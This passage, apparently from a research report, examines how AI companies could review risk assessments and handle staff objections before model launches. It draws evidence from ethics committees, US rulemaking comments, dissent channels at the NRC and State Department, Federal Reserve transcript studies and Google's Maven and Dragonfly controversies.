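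Some other disagreements do have a right answer. In the herbal medicine exercise, committees disagreed about what "storage" means in Britain's law on human tissue, and they can't all have been right. National guidance doesn't always resolve these disagreements. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* describes research on the genetics of sepsis that won approval at only some of the participating centres in Italy and Israel, although both countries had such guidance.

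When a question has a right answer, disagreement between committees sets a minimum error rate. If nine committees approve a study and three reject it, at least three of the twelve are wrong, or 25%. For the herbal medicine trial, the minimum would be 40%. The true rate could be much higher, because the majority may be wrong.

Asking more committees helps only if each is usually right. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority of independent judges is more reliable than one judge if each is right more than half the time, and less reliable if each is usually wrong. If three independent committees each have a 75% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time, compared with about 35% if each has a 40% chance.

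When boards decide inconsistently, researchers can also improve their chances of approval by applying repeatedly. *More Than Cheating* (Spellecy and May, 2012) discusses "IRB shopping", in which researchers submit a protocol to one board after another until one approves it. Suppose a bad study has a 25% chance of approval each time and the boards decide independently. Its chance of being approved within three attempts is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. Gale and colleagues suggest that researchers who still think an objection is unjustified should try another committee, which British guidance allows.

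An AI company usually has only one committee, but its executives could resubmit a rejected launch with a few new tests. Having a single committee also makes inconsistency hard to see, because the company gets only one answer each time and never learns whether five other equally qualified people would have decided differently.

Spellecy and May also cite surveys finding that clinical researchers commonly deceived boards, in ways ranging from leaving out information to lying. A board is unlikely to notice what an application leaves out, but someone in a nearby laboratory might.

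### Opening the boards

Ethics boards usually meet in private and explain little. In *Opening Closed Doors*, Lynch (2018) argues that they should share as much as confidentiality allows, and encourages researchers to publish their own correspondence with boards. She expects openness to make boards more accountable and consistent, and to let others study them.

Lynch, a specialist in medical ethics and law at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed several changes in an interview with Evans (2019), *Calls for IRB Transparency in a Closed-Door System*. She would let researchers attend meetings, give them fuller reasons for decisions, and build a searchable collection of past decisions for boards to consult. Her best argument is that she sometimes can't justify an off-the-cuff opinion when she tries to write it down, and she wonders whether boards would reach the same decisions if they had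 to justify them in writing. The same reasoning supports making an AI company's named decider answer objections in writing, even if few people ever read the answers.

Lynch accepts that openness has drawbacks. Someone has to remove confidential information from documents, visitors may ask uninformed questions, and fuller records could become evidence in a lawsuit. *Baby Fae and the Media* raises another common objection, that members are more likely to be critical when they feel they are speaking in confidence. A board could largely address this objection by deliberating in private and publishing its reasons afterwards.

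Ethics committee members seem willing to share decisions, at least with other committees. In *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India*, 82% of committee members and 76% of researchers thought a committee that approves a trial should communicate with the committees at other sites and give them extracts of its decisions.

Maryland requires more than this. Anyone can ask for a board's final minutes, and the board must make them available within 30 days, though it may remove confidential passages. This difference in rules makes Maryland's boards worth comparing with those in other states, but nobody seems to have published a comparison.

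In March 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced new rules for biosafety committees, which review research that uses engineered genetic material. From June 1, NIH would publish the names and roles of each committee's members, and it expected institutions to post approved minutes online (NIH, 2025). Institutions can still redact permitted material, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). People no longer have to request minutes of newer meetings, and Baylor College of Medicine's *IBC Meeting Minutes* explains that they can still request older minutes that aren't online.

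No one has published a measurement of whether the NIH rules have changed what committees decide, and the available evidence is closer to an anecdote. In August 2025, the biosafety committee at SDBRI (2025), a biomedical research institute in San Diego, discussed the rules and planned fuller minutes, with a summary of each project and its risk assessment. Fuller minutes help other people find bad decisions, though they don't make the decisions themselves better. Trace and Kolstoe could compare the committees that reviewed the premature baby trial because Gale and colleagues had published the committees' minutes.

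### Reviews for technology research

Ordinary ethics boards focus on protecting the people who take part in a study. An AI project may not endanger any participants but still produce a technology that harms others. Stanford University created its Ethics and Society Review to cover such risks.

Researchers who apply to participating grant programmes can't receive the money until they have completed a review of their project's risks to society. They describe the risks and how they plan to reduce them, and academics from several fields read the statement and may ask for improvements. A 2021 paper by Michael Bernstein and colleagues describes the first year of this process with an AI grant programme, in which the panel reviewed 41 proposals. All the researchers who answered a survey were willing to use the process again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. Because the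 sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 75%.

These results are encouraging, but they are ratings by people whose funding depended on the process, and nobody tested whether the revised projects did less harm. The timing of the review is probably the part most worth copying, because researchers can change a plan more easily before they have spent the grant, just as an AI company can change a training run more easily before it starts.

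Facebook developed its internal research review after a public scandal. For a week in 2012, its researchers changed how many positive or negative posts appeared in the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether this affected the mood of those users' own posts. Many people were angry when the results appeared in 2014. Two of the researchers had ties to Cornell University, but Cornell's ethics board had decided that the project fell outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

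Two Facebook employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, described the new process in 2016. A manager who knows the subject screens each proposal and sends difficult ones to a group of employees with expertise in areas such as law and policy. The group considers the likely benefits and harms, whether the research fits what users would expect, and how the researchers will protect people's data.

The company review process that Jackman and Kanerva describe is closer to an AI safety committee than a university board is, since the reviewers work for the company and the company can change the process when it likes. It would therefore be especially useful to know how often the reviewers stopped or changed a project that executives wanted. Jackman and Kanerva explain the design but don't test how well it works.

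### Testing a committee at an AI company

Ethics boards have several advantages over AI safety committees. Most protocols resemble ones a board has seen before, while an AI committee may have to judge an ability that no model had six months earlier. Rejecting a study is a nuisance for a university, but delaying a model can lose a company a lot of money. If the AI committee objects anyway, executives can usually overrule it.

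However, an AI committee can spend weeks on one model, question the people who built it and ask for new tests, so the British exercises don't show how often two AI committees would disagree. But they are a reason not to assume that a committee is consistent just because its members are experts.

The methods for testing ethics boards would transfer to AI safety committees more easily than the results. GAO suggests giving boards mock protocols to see whether they identify the important ethical problems. An AI company could similarly plant serious faults in old risk assessments, give the assessments to its safety committee and to a random sample of other staff, and count the faults found and false alarms raised by each group. Ten planted faults would be too few, since a committee that found eight could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. Several companies could pool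 their results, or one company could repeat the test over a few years.

A company could also ask committee members to write down their verdicts and reasons separately before they meet. This would take a few minutes and make it harder for the most senior engineer to settle the matter by speaking first. The person making the final decision should know if, for example, three of five members privately opposed a launch that the committee then approved unanimously.

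## Do comments and formal dissent change decisions?

An employee can report a serious fault in a risk assessment and the decider can still launch the project. AI companies publish almost nothing about how often this happens. But the US government has invited comments on its draft regulations since 1946 and now keeps most of them on a public website, so researchers can check whether they changed the final rules.

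### From proposed text to court

Congress leaves many of the details of federal law to agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Before making a binding rule, an agency normally has to publish the proposed text. Anyone may then comment, usually for 30 to 90 days, and the agency must respond to the substantive comments before it issues the final rule, as *Science Use in Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2015) explains. The EPA's responses often run to hundreds of pages. People harmed by the rule can then sue, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency acted arbitrarily, for example by ignoring an important objection.

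An agency doesn't have to agree with the comments it receives, count them as votes, or answer all of them. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that a comment must pass a "threshold requirement of materiality" before an agency's failure to consider it becomes a legal problem. This gives commenters a good reason to include evidence.

Court review can give force to comments that an agency ignores. The US Food and Drug Administration required producers to heat smoked fish enough to prevent botulism. Commenters had warned that so much heat would make smoked whitefish unsellable, but the agency issued its final rule without answering them. In 1977 a federal appeals court refused to enforce the rule against a whitefish processor, partly for that reason. The warning had been on file for years by then, but it had no effect until a court could check whether the agency had answered it.

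An AI company could quickly set up a comment period, but replacing the court would be harder. The nearest equivalent is probably a board or outside reviewer who reads the objections alongside the answers and can send the decision back for reconsideration.

Agencies can skip the comment period if they have "good cause", such as an emergency. A GAO review of major rules from 2013 to 2025 found that agencies rushed out 55 rules in response to COVID-19 and cited good cause for 41. Agencies usually still ask for comments on a rushed rule, but by then the rule is final. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2025), an advocacy group, reports that a 2025 White House memo told agencies to use the same exemption to repeal regulations. If an AI company let urgent launches skip the comment period, executives would probably label most launches urgent.

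### How often the text changes

In *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro examined regulations with especially large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, significantly more often than requests for a different policy. Legal objections tended to get detailed answers but few changes.

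In a newer comparison of wording, *DOCKET* (2026) used an AI model to classify 1,000 pairs, each matching a comment with a provision that the agency had changed or added. The final rule adopted the comment's phrasing in 13.8% of the pairs and addressed its concern in the agency's own words in another 15.8%. The agency rejected the suggestion in 35.4%, and the rest showed no sign of influence. Since the sample contained only provisions that had been changed or added, the success rate for comments in general is probably lower.

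It is much easier to get a response to a comment than to get a decision changed. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love thinks they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

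A decider at an AI company would have a similar incentive to write answers that protect the company. Those answers can still be useful, because colleagues can check claims such as "We tested this in June and the attack failed." If nobody ran the test, the decider will look foolish.

It is also hard to know whether a comment caused the change that followed it. Rules change a great deal between proposal and final text, as the title of Leahey's post *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* indicates. The White House, the agency's own technical staff and the threat of lawsuits can also lead to revisions.

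To better test whether comments cause revisions, Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, tracked individual requirements, such as a single deadline or pollution limit, using 70,075 comments on 36 EPA rulemakings. The EPA revised 69.0% of the 168 requirements that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others. Much of this gap may reflect differences between rulemakings, since controversial rules attract comments and also change more. Within the same rulemaking, the odds of revision were an estimated 1.54 times as high for heavily commented requirements, but the plausible range was 0.83 to 2.87, which includes 1, or no effect.

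Even if comments caused the whole gap, they would account for only about 29 of some 6,300 revisions. That figure probably understates their influence, because fewer than five people can also get a requirement changed, and because Fan and Yao could include only a sample of the comments sent as attachments, which organizations often use. Still, they found that the EPA made most of its revisions to requirements that no commenter in their data had mentioned. They also found no clear difference between requirements that drew opposition and those that drew support. Comments may help mainly by getting officials to look at a passage again, which would be useful in a long risk assessment.

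### Whose comments matter

Susan Webb Yackee and Jason Webb Yackee studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They compared the direction commenters wanted each rule to move with the direction it moved. Business commenters had an important influence on the final text, but other commenters did not. Business influence also grew as businesses supplied a larger share of the comments.

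Balla, Beck and colleagues, in *Lost in the Flood?*, studied letter-writing campaigns, in which an organization supplies a text and its supporters send thousands of copies. They collected 1,049 campaigns on 22 EPA rules from 2012 to 2016, and sampled 417 comments that companies and other organizations had written for themselves. Coders checked whether each final rule was stricter or more lenient than the proposal on five points: who it covered, what it regulated, how tight the limits were, the deadlines, and the monitoring requirements. If a company asked for a later deadline and lighter monitoring but got only the later deadline, its comment scored 0.5.

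| Measure | Organizations' own comments | Mass campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Share that the EPA mentioned in its response | 79% | 81% |
| Average number of mentions | 14 | 3 |
| Average share of requested changes that matched the final rule | 0.42 | 0.26 |

The EPA acknowledged almost everyone and engaged at length with the detailed comments, mentioning one power company's submission 154 times. The gap in the last row is less certain. Regulated companies and their associations wrote 81% of the organizations' comments, while environmental groups and their allies ran most of the campaigns, so the effect of detail is hard to separate from the effect of being a company. In one of the study's three statistical models, the advantage of the detailed comments was no longer significant. A match also doesn't prove influence, because a company may have asked for something the EPA was going to do anyway.

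Topazian and colleagues surveyed 115 former EPA regulators and found that they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations, according to Tran and colleagues. Broad support may also make comments more effective. Maraam Dwidar found that agencies were especially likely to change rules for coalitions of varied organizations, the Niskanen Center reports. Similarly, an objection signed by a virologist, a security engineer and a lawyer might impress an AI company's decision-maker more than one signed by three virologists, though nobody has tested this.

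Many of the important conversations may take place before there is anything to comment on. Yackee (2014), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, points out that interest groups lobby officials off the record while an agency is still drafting, to shape the proposal or keep it off the agenda. At an AI company, the product team sees the decider every week and can do the same without thinking of it as lobbying. By the time other staff read the risk assessment, the company may already have promised customers a launch date.

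The duty to respond also has drawbacks. In The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, the law professor Richard Pierce argues that the process always causes significant delay and favours the firms that agencies regulate. Other scholars dispute how serious the delay is. Regulated firms can afford to send hundreds of pages of comments, and an agency can be sued for missing a single point in them. A company could avoid the worst of these problems by limiting the length of objections and requiring objectors to name the conclusion they dispute.

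### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal the net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging extra for faster access to them. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

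People on both sides of the net neutrality debate submitted fake comments. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million in favour of net neutrality, and investigators never found out who sent another 1.6 million. A broadband industry group that supported repeal spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million comments, or about 50 cents each. The firms it hired copied names and addresses they already held and said those people had agreed to take part. One firm used information from a data breach. According to internal documents, the campaign was meant to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud.

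The FCC went ahead with the repeal, and there is little reason to think the fake comments changed its mind. *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking* calls the alarm about them "over-wrought" because it rests on a misunderstanding of what the process is for. If comments are not votes, eight million copies of an argument should count no more than one. Politicians do sometimes count them, though. In 2014 the FCC proposed allowing paid fast lanes, and it dropped the plan the following year after a flood of mostly hostile comments. Balla and colleagues cite this as a case where campaigns seem to have worked, but President Obama had also publicly asked for stronger rules, so the comments may not deserve all the credit.

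Stolen identities would not be much of a problem inside a company, where staff have to log in. If the company allows anonymous comments, it can give each employee one permanent alias, as Synlett does with its reviewers. A manager could still ask a team to post supportive comments before a launch, and many would comply without any explicit threat to their bonuses. Employees could also use AI models to write long objections in seconds, leaving the decider with hundreds of pages to answer. Both problems would be less serious if the decider answered each distinct argument once and never reported how many comments were for or against.

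### Differing opinions at the nuclear regulator

A public commenter doesn't work for the agency, so they can't lose a promotion over a comment. Two American systems for dissent by government staff are a closer comparison for employees of an AI company.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees nuclear power plants, created its Differing Professional Opinion process after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. An engineer who disagrees with an agency position normally talks to a manager first. If that doesn't settle it, the engineer submits a written statement of the agency's position, the objection and the possible consequences. The head of the responsible office appoints a small panel, usually of three people, and the engineer can suggest candidates for one of the places. The panel interviews the engineer, writes down what the dispute is about, and reports to the office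 head, who sends the engineer a written decision. The engineer can appeal that decision to a more senior executive.

An engineer needs only a different professional judgement to use the process, and doesn't have to accuse anyone of breaking a rule. This makes the process a useful model for risk assessments.

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use its formal dissent process only a handful of times a year, and the agency often stands by its position. In 2013 Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for. He wanted it shut until the owner showed that it was safe. The panel that reviewed his case disagreed, as did the executive who considered his appeal in 2014, and the plant kept running. Peck may have been wrong, so the outcome doesn't show that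 the process failed. People who understood the subject considered his argument, and their reasons are on record.

Joram Hopenfeld, another NRC engineer, had more success but waited far longer. In the early 1990s he objected to criteria that let plants keep using some damaged steam generator tubes. In 2001 an expert advisory committee reported that the criteria could be adequate, but it agreed with several of his technical points and called for more work on them. A company that launches a new model every few months would need an answer in days.

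The NRC has a quicker procedure, called non-concurrence, that lets staff object to a draft before managers sign it. The objection and the response stay attached to the document as it moves up the management chain, so whoever signs it can read both. An AI company could copy this procedure almost unchanged. It would also stop an intermediate manager from turning "two of us think this test is invalid" into "some questions remain about testing".

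### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971, after complaints that the department had suppressed or ignored criticism during the Vietnam War. Diplomats can use it to send messages, known as dissent cables, about substantive foreign policy questions that ordinary channels have not dealt with fully and in time. Complaints about management or personnel don't qualify. The cable goes to senior officials, and the Policy Planning Staff, which advises the secretary of state, must acknowledge it within two days and reply within 30 to 60 days.

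Diplomats sent 123 dissent cables in the channel's first forty years, or about three a year. They sent 28 in 1977, when the Carter administration encouraged dissent or at least didn't hold it against them. By 1982, under Ronald Reagan, the number had fallen to five, because diplomats thought the new leadership wasn't interested and feared for their careers. The written rules had changed much less than diplomats' expectations of how dissent would be received, so a company can't judge its own channel by reading the policy.

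It is hard to name many decisions that a dissent cable changed. Some people credit a 1992 cable on the genocide in Bosnia with helping to bring about the 1995 peace agreement, though much else happened in between. In July 2021, diplomats in Kabul warned in a cable that the Afghan government might collapse. It fell about a month later, before the final deadline for a reply. In January 2017, about 1,000 diplomats signed a cable against President Trump's ban on travel from seven mostly Muslim countries. His press secretary said they should "either get with the program or they can go". A federal judge blocked the ban within days, after two states sued.

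The rules forbid retaliation, but they haven't always prevented it. In 1994 four diplomats in Dublin used the channel to oppose their ambassador's decision to support a visa for Gerry Adams, the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin. The ambassador gave two of them damaging performance appraisals and shut them out of embassy events. The department's inspector general investigated for a year and found that she had retaliated. The finding may have made other ambassadors more careful.

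In 2020 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, examined dissent channels at the State Department and five other federal agencies. It found that staff used most of the channels infrequently and often thought them ineffective, and that many feared retaliation. Low use could mean that an agency is well run and settles most disagreements before anyone needs a formal process, but fear of retaliation is harder to explain that way.

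### Reporting channels at AI companies

AI companies have mostly built channels for reporting broken rules. Anthropic's noncompliance policy covers suspected violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Employees can report anonymously through an outside platform, and the policy promises protection from retaliation. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), a commentary by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, describes where reports went as of December 2025. They went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if they concerned that officer. The officer also helps decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, so the route to the president matters especially to employees who want to challenge such a decision.

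AIWI welcomed the policy and noted that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to commit publicly to monitoring how well its channel works. It objected that the policy covers only some misconduct, and that Anthropic had not published the policies covering other misconduct and breaches of the law. A later update, posted in March 2026, added more ways to report and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation, according to Anthropic's notes on policy changes. That should help employees who are unsure, though they still have to frame the problem as a possible violation.

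Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists the anonymous line, an emergency system for harmful uses of the company's products, and a broader forum where staff can share concerns and suggest safety improvements. The forum is the natural place to argue that a risk report reaches the wrong conclusion, but the list doesn't give a deadline for replies or name a person who has to answer. Feedback on a draft risk report has stronger standing than a forum post because it goes to Anthropic's board.

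OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a controversy over restrictions on its staff. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* finds that the policy is general and offers few specific protections. It also criticizes the policy for sending reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. AIWI found in December 2025 that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had published either no whistleblowing policy or only fragments of one.

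AIWI also gives a reason to be careful with any internal channel. Of the successful whistleblowers that the US Securities and Exchange Commission recorded in 2021, 75% had reported internally first, as had 95% of the people in its documented retaliation cases. These percentages describe different groups of people, and a company can't easily punish someone who has gone to a regulator in secret, so they don't establish that going to an employer first makes retaliation about six times as likely, as a direct comparison would imply. They still suggest that a promise not to retaliate needs somebody outside the employee's chain of command to enforce it.

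California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, provides some outside enforcement. It bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to a manager, the state attorney general or federal authorities. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal process for anonymous reports, with regular updates, like the one Illinois has since required.

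The provision on dangers is valuable because it can apply even when a company has followed all of its own rules. However, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, and many useful objections are more modest. A biologist might think that a laboratory test understates how much a model helps novices, without believing that a catastrophe is likely. SB 53's special protection also covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Open review is supposed to attract readers such as an engineer from another team who spots a mistake, but that engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking and not mere disagreement with a colleague's estimate.

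### What makes an objection count

None of these systems was designed for a model launch, and each lacks something that an employee disputing a risk assessment would need.

| System | Before the decision? | Written answer? | Route past the decider? | Protection for the objector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on US regulations | Yes, usually | Yes, to substantive comments | The courts | Rarely needed |
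| NRC differing opinion | Often only afterwards | Yes | Appeal to a senior executive | Rule against retaliation |
| Dissent Channel | No link to a decision date | Yes, within 30 to 60 days | Senior officials see the cable | Rule against retaliation |
| SB 53 internal process | No link to a decision date | Monthly updates | Directors and the attorney general | Law, for certain risk staff |

Timing is the easiest thing to fix. The comment period should close while the company can still delay the launch without breaking a promise to customers, and the decision-maker should have to finish answering the comments before approving anything. If a test changes after the period closes, the people who objected to the old version need a day or two to review the new one.

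The decider should state in writing whether they accept the objection and what will change, or why nothing will. The objector should get this answer directly, since they are the most likely to notice if it addresses a slightly different question. Someone who still disagrees should be able to send the exchange to a board member or outside reviewer who can postpone the launch. To prevent anyone with a grievance from using this as a veto, the company could require a second signature from an employee on another team.

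Protecting objectors is the hardest part, because a manager can punish someone without mentioning the objection. A year after an objection, the company could have someone outside the objector's management chain compare the objector's pay, appraisals and assignments with those of similar colleagues. With only a few objectors a year, no statistical test would detect a modest penalty, but a reviewer could still notice two bad appraisals like those in Dublin.

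For each launch, a company could publish how many substantive objections the decider received and how many led to a change in the assessment, the safeguards or the launch date. Few changes might mean that the assessment was good, but if no objection led to a change in ten launches, staff could reasonably conclude that commenting was a waste of time.

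## Does a wider audience make risk assessments more candid or less?

Staff can only object to what they can read, and a risk assessment written for a wide audience may leave out the worst facts. Suppose an author knows that nobody has read the monitoring alerts at weekends since May. The author might say so to five committee members but tell the whole company that "coverage varies", for fear of humiliating the monitoring team or seeing the sentence in a newspaper. However, the wider audience also includes the engineer who is supposed to read those alerts, and who could point out what is missing.

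A self-interested author would admit a damaging fact if *dK* > *C*, where *d* is the chance of being caught hiding it, *K* is the harm to the author from being caught, and *C* is the harm to the author from admitting it. If each reader has a 2% chance of knowing the fact and mentioning it, *d* is about 10% with five readers, 87% with a hundred and almost 100% with a thousand. Going from five readers to a hundred gives the author a much better reason to be honest, but going on to a thousand adds little, while *C* may keep rising because a leak becomes more likely. These numbers are invented, and most authors are less calculating than this, but candour may well peak at a few hundred informed readers.

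### The Federal Reserve finds its old transcripts

The best natural experiment on this question took place at the US central bank. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, has 19 members: seven governors in Washington and the presidents of 12 regional banks. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed staff then recorded over the tapes. In October 1993, most members learned that typed transcripts of the meetings were in an archive.

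The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members expected it to do the same with new ones. Alan Greenspan, then the chair, had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". He gave way under pressure from Congress (Rugaber, 2026, *Warsh's gamble*).

*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) compared the four years before the discovery with the four years after, for the 19 people who were members at the time. It analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members give their views on the economy, usually prepared in advance. In the second, they respond to the chair's proposal on interest rates.

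| Average change per member | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% | +30% |
| Statements | −10% (could be chance) | −16% |
| Questions | −3% (could be chance) | −29% |
| Numbers used | +53% | +45% |

Members came with longer speeches and more data, and in the policy discussion they questioned each other less. But the economy also changed over those eight years, and the Fed started lightly editing the transcripts, which may have removed some short remarks. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer and more experienced members at the same meetings, on the theory that newer members had more to gain from impressing outsiders. They estimated

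*yᵢₜ* = *αᵢ* + *δₜ* + *ηEᵢₜ* + *φTₜEᵢₜ* + *εᵢₜ*

Here *yᵢₜ* is a feature of member *i*'s speech at meeting *t*, such as how many numbers it contained. The member's usual level is *αᵢ*, and *δₜ* is the effect of anything that affected everyone at that meeting. *E* is years of experience at the Fed, and *T* is 1 after the discovery and 0 before it. The key term is *φ*, the change in the effect of each additional year of experience once members expected publication. The unexplained remainder is *ε*.

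For numbers in the economic discussion, *φ* was −0.21. This means that a newcomer's use of numbers rose by about 4.2 per meeting relative to that of a colleague with 20 more years of experience, which is half of what the average member had used. Newcomers also covered a wider range of topics there. In the policy discussion, however, they spoke up less often than veterans, asked fewer questions, kept to fewer topics and sounded less like people who disagreed with Greenspan. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the discovery had happened in October 1990, they found almost none of these differences.

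Publicity thus seems to have made members both better prepared and more conformist. To weigh these effects, Hansen and colleagues checked whether the topics a member raised came up later in colleagues' remarks. Newer members became more influential by this measure, particularly over Greenspan, and the researchers concluded that the extra preparation mattered at least as much as the conformity. That may be right, but newcomers who studied harder could also have become better at guessing what Greenspan would want to talk about next.

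### Fewer dissents, and a meeting on Monday

Meade and Stasavage (2004), in *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent*, studied disagreement directly, using a record of the policy each member argued for. They found that the decision to publish made members less willing to voice dissent on interest rates and on the likely direction of future policy.

*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) reports from the same record that voting members voiced disagreement 48 times in 1989–92 and 27 times in 1994–97, over the same number of meetings. Dissenting votes fell from 35 to 13. The decisions don't seem to have become easier, since the Fed changed interest rates twice as often in the second period. But when Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's measure in their own analysis, they found no significant difference between newer and longer-serving members. Open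 dissent therefore fairly clearly fell, but it is less clear that career worries were the reason.

Swank and colleagues suspect that some of the arguments moved into private meetings. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, recalled that Greenspan at first visited governors one by one before each meeting, and later used the governors' own meeting the day before. Meyer called the discussion there "a much truer give-and-take", and the regional presidents did not attend it. The drop in voiced dissents fits the suspicion, since governors' dissents fell from 17 to 5 while those of the voting presidents fell only from 31 to 22. But Meyer arrived after the change, so his account can't show that publication caused the private meetings. Hansen and colleagues' results also grew stronger when they left out the governors, so private meetings among governors can't explain all of the conformity.

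Secrecy can distort decisions as well. Swank and colleagues model a three-person committee whose members want to look competent. Competent members always judge correctly, and the others guess. Suppose outsiders give each member a 50% chance of being competent and believe that the committee acts only when all three agree. They raise their estimate to 64% if it acts, because agreement is a sign of competence, and lower it to 46% if it doesn't. Members who care enough about their reputations will therefore sometimes act when only two of them are convinced. A safety committee that meets in private and needs every member's consent to approve a launch would have the same reason to hide one member's doubts.

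In the newest study, *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) used a statistical model of the Fed committee's deliberations from 1970 to 2008 to test whether publicity improved members' advice. They estimate that it reduced dissent on average but made correct recommendations more likely overall. Members did better in recessions and worse in booms. The main reason, in the model, is that members who habitually favoured high or low interest rates suppressed that habit to look competent and unbiased. This result favours openness, but it depends on the model's assumptions because nobody can observe the correct interest rate.

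People without a vote may find it easier to disagree. From 1989 to 1997, non-voting members of the Federal Reserve's interest rate committee voiced disagreement on rates 19.3% of the time and voting members 11.8%, according to Meade (2005). Readers of a risk assessment don't vote either, so this is mildly encouraging for open review. However, all the non-voters were regional presidents, who may have disagreed with Chairman Greenspan more whether or not they had a vote.

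What members of the Fed's committee said went into a record that strangers would read five years later. An AI company's staff, including the author's boss and friends, would read a risk assessment at once, so the social pressure on the author is probably stronger. But colleagues also know things that the Fed's distant readers did not, and can catch an omission while it still matters. The Fed studies are therefore much better evidence of how candor is affected by the fear of being judged than by the fear of being caught leaving something out.

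A risk assessment is also a prepared document, more like the economic discussion, where publicity had mostly good effects. A company could therefore circulate the assessment and the reasons for the decision, while letting its writers argue over drafts in private.

### Curtains in a phone factory

In *The Transparency Paradox*, Harvard researcher Ethan Bernstein (2012) examines what happens when managers can watch people work all day. He describes a factory in southern China with 14,000 employees, part of the world's second-largest maker of mobile phones. Managers could see across floors the length of several football pitches and tell each worker's job from the colour of their hat.

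Bernstein first placed three Chinese-born students on the assembly lines as ordinary workers. Only three senior managers at the plant knew who they were. During breaks, the students recorded what they had seen, and they collected about 800 hours of observations in a month. They found that workers had developed better ways of doing their jobs but hid them by following the official method when a manager came near, because explaining an unofficial method took time and might get them into trouble.

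In the experiment that followed, Bernstein had curtains hung around a few of the lines. Output on those lines rose by roughly 10 to 15%, and the gain lasted for months. Behind the curtains, workers could still see each other, but they could try out small improvements, swap tasks and fix problems without outsiders watching.

Bernstein cites an early example of this hiding from a 1959 study, in which managers ordered to carry out surprise inspections telephoned ahead with the time, starting point and route. Harvard Business Review's *The Transparency Trap* (2014) adds that people who feel exposed sometimes stop experimenting, and that some organizations have responded by setting up zones of privacy.

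Much of what the phone workers hid was useful, and the factory could still measure their output by counting phones. A team at an AI company might be hiding that it skipped a test, and privacy would make that easier. The experiment therefore gives some support for letting a team make mistakes in early drafts, or write "this safeguard may be useless" in its notes, without several hundred people watching, but little support for keeping a finished risk assessment from staff.

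Monitoring of the work itself may also affect candour. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for problems, including worrying behaviour by employees. There are good security reasons to do this, but staff who know about the logs may save their franker thoughts for unrecorded conversations.

### Maven and Dragonfly at Google

Google used to let its employees read an unusual amount of their colleagues' work, including most of its code. In early 2018, news spread on internal mailing lists that the company was helping the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Executives told staff that the contract was worth $9 million. In internal emails that later reached reporters, the figure was $15 million, and Google's sales team hoped it could grow to $250 million a year.

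About 4,000 employees signed a letter against the work and around a dozen resigned. Google said the technology only flagged images for people to review and was not meant for offensive use. In June 2018 it announced it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Staff had won, but Google dropped the pledge on weapons in 2025.

Dragonfly, a censored search app for China, was much more secret. Only a few hundred of Google's roughly 88,000 employees knew about it before The Intercept, a news website, described it in August 2018 using internal documents. Managers reportedly cut off access to documents about the project within days. About 1,400 employees said in a signed letter that they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their work. The Intercept reported that in September an engineer circulated a memo saying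 the app would make users log in and would track their location, and that Google told staff to delete the memo.

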